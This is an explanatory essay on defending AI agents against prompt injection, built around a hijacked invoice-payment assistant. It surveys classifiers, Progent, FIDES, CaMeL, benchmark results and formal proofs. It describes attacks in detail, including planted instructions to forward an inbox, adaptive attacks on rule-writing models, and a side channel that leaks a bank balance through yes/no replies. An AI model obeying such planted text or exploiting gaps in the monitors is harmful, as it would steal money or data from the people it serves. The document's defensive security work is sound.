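Withholding context from a checker can make it allow harmful actions and block safe ones. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier may allow risky actions when it doesn't know enough about the user's systems. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to remove temporary build files and rebuild a program, and the agent proposes the standard command, "make clean && make". A file in the project determines what "clean" deletes, so a checker that receives only the command can't tell whether it will delete only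 temporary files or the source code and its history.

Legitimate actions can look wrong for the same reason. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up the job's number, the classifier receives a number the user never mentioned and can't determine whether the agent found it in the system's records or made it up. Anthropic accepts this drawback in exchange for resistance to injection.

Sometimes the agent can supply the missing fact. For example, the classifier blocks a command that deletes a folder if the command identifies the folder only by a variable whose value the classifier can't determine. It may allow the command once the agent writes out the full path.

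The invoice assistant would have this problem with every payment. The owner says "pay this month's invoices", and the account numbers come from emails and files the checker doesn't receive. The checker can't tell the supplier's real account from the thief's, so it would block both payments if it were strict and allow both if it were lenient.

The remedy is to give the checker facts from a source the attacker can't write to. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. Anthropic added facts of this kind, along with new rules for handling data, after the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about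 half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. For the invoice, the payment service could supply the fact that the firm has never paid this account.

Wu and colleagues propose showing the checker what a command does. Their system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace and runs the command there without network access. The checker, a language model, then receives a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. If the checker approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot.

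Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary command started a hidden harmful program. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the program was harmless. They built the benchmark themselves and ran each task once. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the result doesn't measure Anthropic's product as sold.

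Caper gives up some independence to get this evidence. Its checker receives tool outputs and excerpts from changed files, which an attacker may have written. The checker is instructed not to obey them. Caper also can't try out a payment, because restoring a snapshot doesn't reverse it.

OpenAI similarly uses a second agent to review requests by its coding agent, Codex, to act outside the sandbox, the restricted area in which Codex normally works. According to OpenAI's documentation, this reviewer typically receives tool outputs and Codex's updates to the user. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer. The test doesn't show whether the reviewer would have done better without the tool outputs, since Codex and Claude Code also differ in their models and rules.

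### Whether the final gate can be a model

Anthropic and Google both let a model judge many actions, reasoning that they control what it reads. One argument for using a model is that fixed rules can easily miss some forms of an action. Anthropic notes that a rule requiring permission for commands that begin with "git push" doesn't match "git -C <folder> push", which does the same thing. A language model can recognise both as pushes. It can also judge whether an action fits a request that the rule writers didn't foresee.

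The opposing position is that the final component to release an action must not be a model. Controlling a model's inputs removes the easiest way to manipulate it, but an attacker can still look for actions that the model wrongly classifies as authorised. A model also cannot be tested completely, as Anderson requires.

In its own guide, Anthropic directs administrators to block actions that must never run with rules that ordinary code applies before the classifier. Nothing can override these rules. The classifier also has "hard deny" rules that the user's wishes can't override, but these are written in plain English, and a model decides whether they apply.

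For payments, the second position is more convincing. An account number is either in the supplier file or not, so a model would add nothing to the comparison. The firm could still use a model to watch the assistant's less predictable actions, such as sending a list of suppliers to an outside address. It should let the model block an action but never waive another check, because if the model's approval could replace the phone call, the thief would only need to fool the model.

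## Rules enforced outside the model

Engineers can place a program at the tool call, where the model's output becomes an action. The model can propose any call, but the program runs only those that fixed rules allow. For example, the program might compare an account number with a list, and the result would be the same whatever emails the model had read. An attacker who controls the model still needs a profitable action within the rules, or a way to change or bypass them.

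### One rule for the invoice assistant

The firm could give its payment program this rule:

*send the payment only if the account is in the supplier file and the amount ≤ 5,000 pounds; otherwise hold it for the owner*

Suppose the thief's email has completely hijacked the assistant, which orders a payment of 4,800 pounds to the thief's account. The amount is within the limit, but the account isn't in the supplier file, so the program holds the payment. If the assistant tries again with a different payment reference or a note that the owner has agreed, the program still holds the payment, because it reads only the account and the amount.

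The hijacked assistant can still do whatever the rule allows. It could pay a real supplier's 500-pound invoice 20 times in an afternoon, sending 5,000 pounds each time. The thief gains nothing unless he works for the supplier, but the firm would have to recover almost 100,000 pounds. The program therefore also needs a limit on the monthly total and a record of which purchase orders it has already paid.

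The refund cap in OpenAI's 2026 guidance on prompt injection serves the same purpose by limiting how much the firm loses when somebody does deceive the agent. The firm would therefore choose its limits based on the loss it could bear, not on how often it expects an attack to succeed.

### Progent checks the tool and its arguments

One rule may be enough for an assistant with one dangerous tool. But a general assistant that sends email, posts messages and edits files needs different permissions for each request, and few users would write them by hand.

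*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the rules for each request and ordinary code enforce them. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum amount, a list of recipients or a pattern that the text must match. The code applies prohibitions first and refuses any call that no rule allows. The agent then receives an error message with the reason, so it can look for another way to finish the task.

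In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first set of rules allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes allowing the tools for both tasks. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

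The weak point is that the model has to read tool results to update the rules, and an attacker may have written some of them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile results could lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. Progent's answer is an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. It searches for a call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not. The new rules take effect automatically only if there is no such call:

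*calls allowed by the new rules ⊆ calls allowed by the old rules*

Any other update is an expansion, and somebody has to approve it. A deceived model can therefore propose permission to email Eve but can't grant it. Only 6% of the updates in Shi and colleagues' tests were expansions, so a human reviewer would get few requests.

This guarantee depends on how good the first set of rules is. The owner's request to "pay this month's invoices" contains no account numbers. If the model's first rules allow payments to any account, they already allow payments to the thief's. After reading the thief's email, the model might narrow the rule to his account alone, and this change would take effect without approval because it only removes permissions. If the first rules allow no payments, adding any account expands permissions, so the owner has to approve or reject each one.

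The firm can avoid both outcomes by writing the supplier rule itself. Progent supports generic policies, which a person writes and no model can change. The model-written rules still decide any call that the generic policy neither allows nor forbids, so the firm should write "forbid payments to accounts outside the supplier file". If it writes "allow payments to accounts in the supplier file" instead, the model-written rules will decide whether to allow a payment to the thief's account.

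### Results on AgentDojo

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that much of this research uses. It simulates four settings: an office with email, calendar and files; a Slack workspace; a travel-booking service; and a bank. The agent has 97 user tasks to complete. Attackers plant instructions in the data the agent fetches, with goals such as sending money or leaking data. The benchmark pairs user tasks with attackers' goals in the same setting, which gives 629 security cases. Software checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded.

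Without a defence, attacks on an agent running GPT-4o succeeded 39.9% of the time. With Progent, 1.0% succeeded, and the agent remained about as useful. In that test, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the rules, to imitate a careless user. When they kept the first set of rules throughout, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, but Shi and colleagues assumed that this reviewer had strong security awareness. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, which suggests that ordinary users would do worse.

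The rules also helped models that already resisted injection. For Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, they reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules stopped these attacks too.

Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to choose a different, legitimate hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could falsify it, and that even a person couldn't tell. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a test of injections, but the thief's plain email works the same way. Progent explicitly doesn't cover harm within the permissions a task needs, so the firm has to make those permissions narrow enough to exclude the thief's account.

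### An attacker who knows about Progent

AgentDojo uses a fixed list of attacks, and adaptive attackers had already beaten most of the filters and trained defences that did well on such lists. Shi and colleagues therefore also tried adaptive attacks, such as planting instructions for the rule-writing model to allow the tools the attack needed. These succeeded only slightly more often than the fixed attacks.

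Narisetty and colleagues then ran an independent test in which a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, both acted as the agent and wrote the rules. Their adapted attack presented the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised, so that the rule-writing model would permit it. They ran every test three times, and the table gives average results for three of AgentDojo's settings, all under attack.

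| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Successful attacks, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Successful attacks, office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Successful attacks, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adapted attack did worse than the standard one, probably because the disguise also made the instruction less forceful, so the agent was less likely to obey it. A better attacker might write one passage for the agent and another for the rule-writing model. Narisetty and colleagues tested only one attack design, with eight user tasks per setting. They didn't try computer-optimised attacks or attacks restricted to actions the rules already allowed. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools based on this kind of enforcement. They call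 the result preliminary and don't claim that Progent is unbreakable.

The loss of usefulness is harder to dismiss. In the office setting, the small model ignored every injection even without Progent. Adding Progent roughly halved the share of completed tasks, from 56.3% to 28.5%, with no measurable gain in security. It also made about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues found no comparable loss of usefulness when GPT-4o wrote the rules, so a weak rule-writing model may explain much of the drop.

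### FIDES follows where data came from and who may read them

Progent checks the values in a call without tracking where they came from. If its rules allow the assistant to email a supplier, they may also allow it to include the firm's bank balance in the email. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that attaches two labels to each piece of data. An integrity label records whether the data are trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read them.

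Integrity labels combine like provenance labels, so the result takes the lowest trust of its parts. For confidentiality, only people who may read every part may read the whole:

*readers of the result = readers of part 1 ∩ readers of part 2*

Suppose that the owner and her accountant may read the bank balance, and that the owner and the supplier may read an invoice. Only the owner may then read a message that draws on both. Before each tool call, ordinary code can check two policies:

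1. An action with consequences may run only if the decision to take it, and the arguments that matter, depend on trusted data.
2. Data may leave only if everyone who would receive them is among their permitted readers.

The second policy limits what a hijacked agent can leak, though it doesn't prevent hijacking on its own. Developers can also set different requirements for different arguments. For example, they might require a message's recipient to come from trusted data but let its body contain text from the web.

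FIDES also builds on the dual-model pattern. It keeps untrusted text in variables that only an isolated model reads. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in her email, the planning model can have the isolated model check for a request. The answer can only be yes or no, so an attacker can't use it to pass on a new command. If there is a request, the isolated model extracts the details into a variable, which the calendar tool uses without the planning model reading them.

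Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may accept such a one-bit answer even though it depends on untrusted text. That seems reasonable for a calendar, where the worst result is probably a false meeting. For payments, one bit is enough to do harm. If the planning model's question is whether the supplier has confirmed its new account, the thief's email can make the answer yes.

Costa and colleagues counted successful attacks in AgentDojo tests, leaving out actions that their policy permitted and attacks that only changed text. By this count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent without policy checks. The count was 21 for FIDES without the checks, because its planning model could still open variables containing hostile text, and zero for FIDES with them. The benchmark's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with the checks, but the researchers inspected them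 and judged that none were real.

They also labelled as untrusted every field that any AgentDojo attack used, so the labels covered every entry point in the test. A firm labelling its own data doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted when a developer forgets to label it, so a missed label can let an attack through.

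### When the content has to decide the action

The policy checks make FIDES much less useful. The table gives the share of user tasks that GPT-4o agents completed without an attack, and the share of tasks in which the agent has to read data before it can plan its steps.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks | Tasks whose steps depend on the data |
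|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

In every setting except travel, FIDES did better than an ordinary agent with checks added. Part of the remaining loss came from the model, which sometimes confused variable names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

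A better model won't recover all the bank tasks, because many of them require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. The policy is meant to stop untrusted text from determining payments, so it can't allow a payment determined by a bill in an untrusted file. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem in this area. CaMeL and RTBAS, another system of this kind, ask the user to approve the action, but users may approve too readily.

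For invoices, taking the account number from the supplier file avoids most of the conflict. This doesn't work for tasks such as "do whatever the client asks in this message", where the message is the only record of what the client wants.

Withholding text can also leave the agent with too little evidence. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction's subject line, so the agent changed the password because the amount was large. The benchmark counted this as a success and the action broke no policy, but the agent might also have changed the password over a large, normal payment.

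### CaMeL runs a program written in advance

CaMeL, from researchers at Google DeepMind, goes further in separating the plan from the data. A model that has seen only the user's request writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter then runs the program line by line. For this month's invoices, the program might look like this:

```
for email in invoices_this_month():
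    supplier = ask_reader(email, "Which supplier?")
    amount = ask_reader(email, "Amount due?")
    pay(account_on_file(supplier), amount)
```

As in the dual-model pattern, the thief's email can influence the isolated reader model's answers but can't add a line to the program. The interpreter also tags each value with its sources and who may read it. Before *pay* runs, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the program had taken the account number from the email, the tag would show this and a suitable policy would block the payment.

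Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, running on OpenAI's o3, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's stated threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

Developers have to rebuild an agent to use CaMeL, but they can put Progent between an existing agent and its tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because features such as error handling make it hard to prove where information can flow. It recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that always end.

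### What an attacker can infer

Even when the tags stop private data from leaving, an attacker may learn something about it from what the program does. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two such side channels against its own system. If an attacker can make the program fail only when a private value has a certain property, they may learn whether it has that property from whether the next step happens. In the other side channel, a private value affects an action without appearing in it, so the action leaks information about the value.

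Suppose the assistant answers each invoice with "received" or "please resend", depending on what the reader model concludes. If the reader model also has access to the firm's bank balance, an attacker could email it an instruction to choose "received" only when the balance is above 50,000 pounds. Neither reply contains anything private, so both pass a check on their content. But each reply can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 17 emails, the attacker could find any balance below 131,072 pounds to the nearest pound, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072.

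FIDES has a similar limit. Costa and colleagues prove that it satisfies explicit secrecy, which covers data that move directly into an action but not what an attacker can infer from which actions run. They chose this property because a stricter one would forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read something private. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags values with the conditions that led to them. It's simpler for the firm to keep the bank balance away from the model that reads strangers' emails.

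Rules at the tool call also do little about misleading text. An email can make the reader model produce an empty or false summary without triggering any forbidden action, and CaMeL's stated goals exclude such attacks. The false text may lead to a payment if a person acts on it. If the assistant reports that "the supplier confirmed its new account by phone", the owner might add the thief's account to the file herself, and the payment program would then allow the transfer.

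### Tests with more realistic tasks

*AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark with more complex tasks, in which the agent sometimes has to follow helpful instructions it finds along the way. Nearly all the defences that had been almost perfect on earlier benchmarks did much worse on it. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the defences tested included Progent and CaMeL, and the problems included poorly chosen rules and blocked legitimate actions. A defence that ignores every instruction in outside text loses little on a benchmark where most of those instructions are attacks, but in real work it would also ignore legitimate requests, such as an email saying "please use the new order form".

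Results also depend on how researchers configure the defences. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) ran Progent on AgentDyn with rule updates switched off, the default in the software that connects the two, so Progent couldn't add a permission when a legitimate instruction turned out to require another tool. The paper left CaMeL out of its tests on a second benchmark because CaMeL's interpreter and specially written policies wouldn't fit the common set-up without replacing the core of the defence. A firm that adopted CaMeL would also have to write policies for its own tools.

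### A proof about leaks

Benchmarks can't rule out a successful attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead proves what an attacker can and can't learn from certain agents. The proof needs a definition of a leak. The classical definition, which counts anything the attacker receives that depends on private data, is too strict. An assistant that uses the user's calendar to answer meeting requests would count as leaking data, even though the user wants it to do this.

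Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same rules, but whose model never obeys outside text. The agent is relatively secure under this condition:

*if an attacker can use an injection to tell two possible secrets apart, he could also tell them apart by sending some input to the reference agent*

Suppose an email says "send your calendar" and the agent obeys. This isn't a leak under the definition, because the attacker could have got the calendar with a genuine meeting request. If the agent also sends the attacker a password-reset code, that is a leak, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

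The main result is a "fence theorem". If the rules withdraw every tool that an injection could call at the first reading of untrusted text, and never restore them, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It also assumes an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. Dongol lists seven further conditions for the software that runs the agent:

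- A trusted program runs the plan, so the model can't skip or alter steps.
- The model can reach tools and outside text only through the monitor that applies the rules.
- Outside text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the reading.
- A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see.
- The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps.
- A new session erases everything the model has kept from outside text.
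- The attacker can't write to sources that the agent treats as trusted.

Dongol applies the definition to 25 small example agents. These are simplified models of each defence, not tests of the products. The table gives some of the results.

| Defence in the example | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent loses web access when it reads an email | Secure |
| The agent loses the power to send only after it has read the email | Leaks |
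| Markers tell the model to ignore commands in outside text | Leaks, unless the model respects the markers |
| The user approves the next use of a tool | Leaks |
| The user approves one exact call | Secure, unless the attacker can time the messages |
| Two models with CaMeL-style tags | Secure, unless the attacker can see refused requests |
| The same tags, but the plan branches on the reader's answer | Leaks |
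| The agent may send one message and does so before reading the email | Secure |

The two approval results support binding an approval to one exact action. In Dongol's example, Alice approves a reply and the assistant gets permission to send one message. A malicious email makes the assistant use that permission to send her private data before the reply goes out. If the approval covers only the exact reply, the assistant can't use it to send anything else.

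In both the fence and the tag examples, the security makes the agent less useful. An agent that loses its email tool can't answer the message it has just read, and the tagged agent refuses even the honest reply. The definition doesn't account for this loss because the reference agent follows the same rules, so even a monitor that refused everything would be relatively secure.

An agent can also count as "secure" while disclosing more than it should. Suppose an agent is meant to tell an attacker only whether a guess at a secret is right, and an injection makes it reveal the whole secret. The agent still counts as secure under Dongol's main definition, because the attacker could have told any two secrets apart by guessing one of them. A stricter version in the same paper rules this out by fixing the reference agent's input before the secret is known.

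Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs, checked the whole theory, so mistakes in the reasoning are unlikely. The bigger uncertainty is how well its assumptions match real products. The proofs don't cover agents whose model chooses each tool call as it goes, which is how the basic agent loop works. They also don't cover hijackings that leak nothing, so they could help the firm protect its list of suppliers but don't address a forged payment of 4,800 pounds.

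### Closing the other routes

The payment program's rule protects the firm only if the assistant has no other way to reach the bank. Dongol gives an unmonitored browser as an example of where the assumptions fail. Progent has a similar gap when developers install it as a proxy between an existing agent and its outside tools, because it can't check tools built into the agent.

Isolation removes such routes. The firm can run the assistant in a sandbox that has no access to the owner's browser, the payment program's files or the rest of the office computer. If the assistant works with several applications, developers can also isolate them from each other. Shi and colleagues describe IsolateGPT, which runs applications separately and asks the user to confirm potentially dangerous exchanges between them.

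The sandbox should also limit outbound connections to the few addresses the assistant needs, such as the mail server and the payment program, so that a hijacked assistant can't upload the supplier list to the thief's website. But this limit doesn't check what the data contain. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected command can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. The firm also needs a rule about recipients, or it can stop the assistant from sending email at all.

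Credentials should be as narrow as the tasks they serve:

| Task | What the assistant receives | What it still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Read-only access to the accounts mailbox | Send mail or delete a warning from the bank |
| Look up a supplier | Read-only access to the supplier file | Add or change an account |
| Propose a payment | A key that the payment program accepts | Log in to the bank |

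Only the payment program holds the bank credential. If attackers steal the assistant's key, they can only propose payments, which the program checks against the same rule. The bank's password-reset links and confirmation codes should go to a mailbox the assistant can't read.

### What firms can use now

Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two toolkits for building agents, and to OpenHands, an existing agent product. Progent reduced the attack success rate to around 1% in each. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that developers can already add such a monitor to an existing agent, at least as a prototype. FIDES takes more work to add, because developers have to adopt its planner.

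Commercial agents already use simpler rules outside the model. Claude Code checks commands against lists of what to allow and refuse, Codex runs in a sandbox, and Chrome limits the sites its agent can use. These controls apply to commands, folders and websites, so they are much coarser than a rule that follows one account number from an email to a payment.

The small firm may not need anything that elaborate. Its bank's list of trusted payees can serve as such a rule, and the bank enforces it on its own computers, where the thief's email can't change it.
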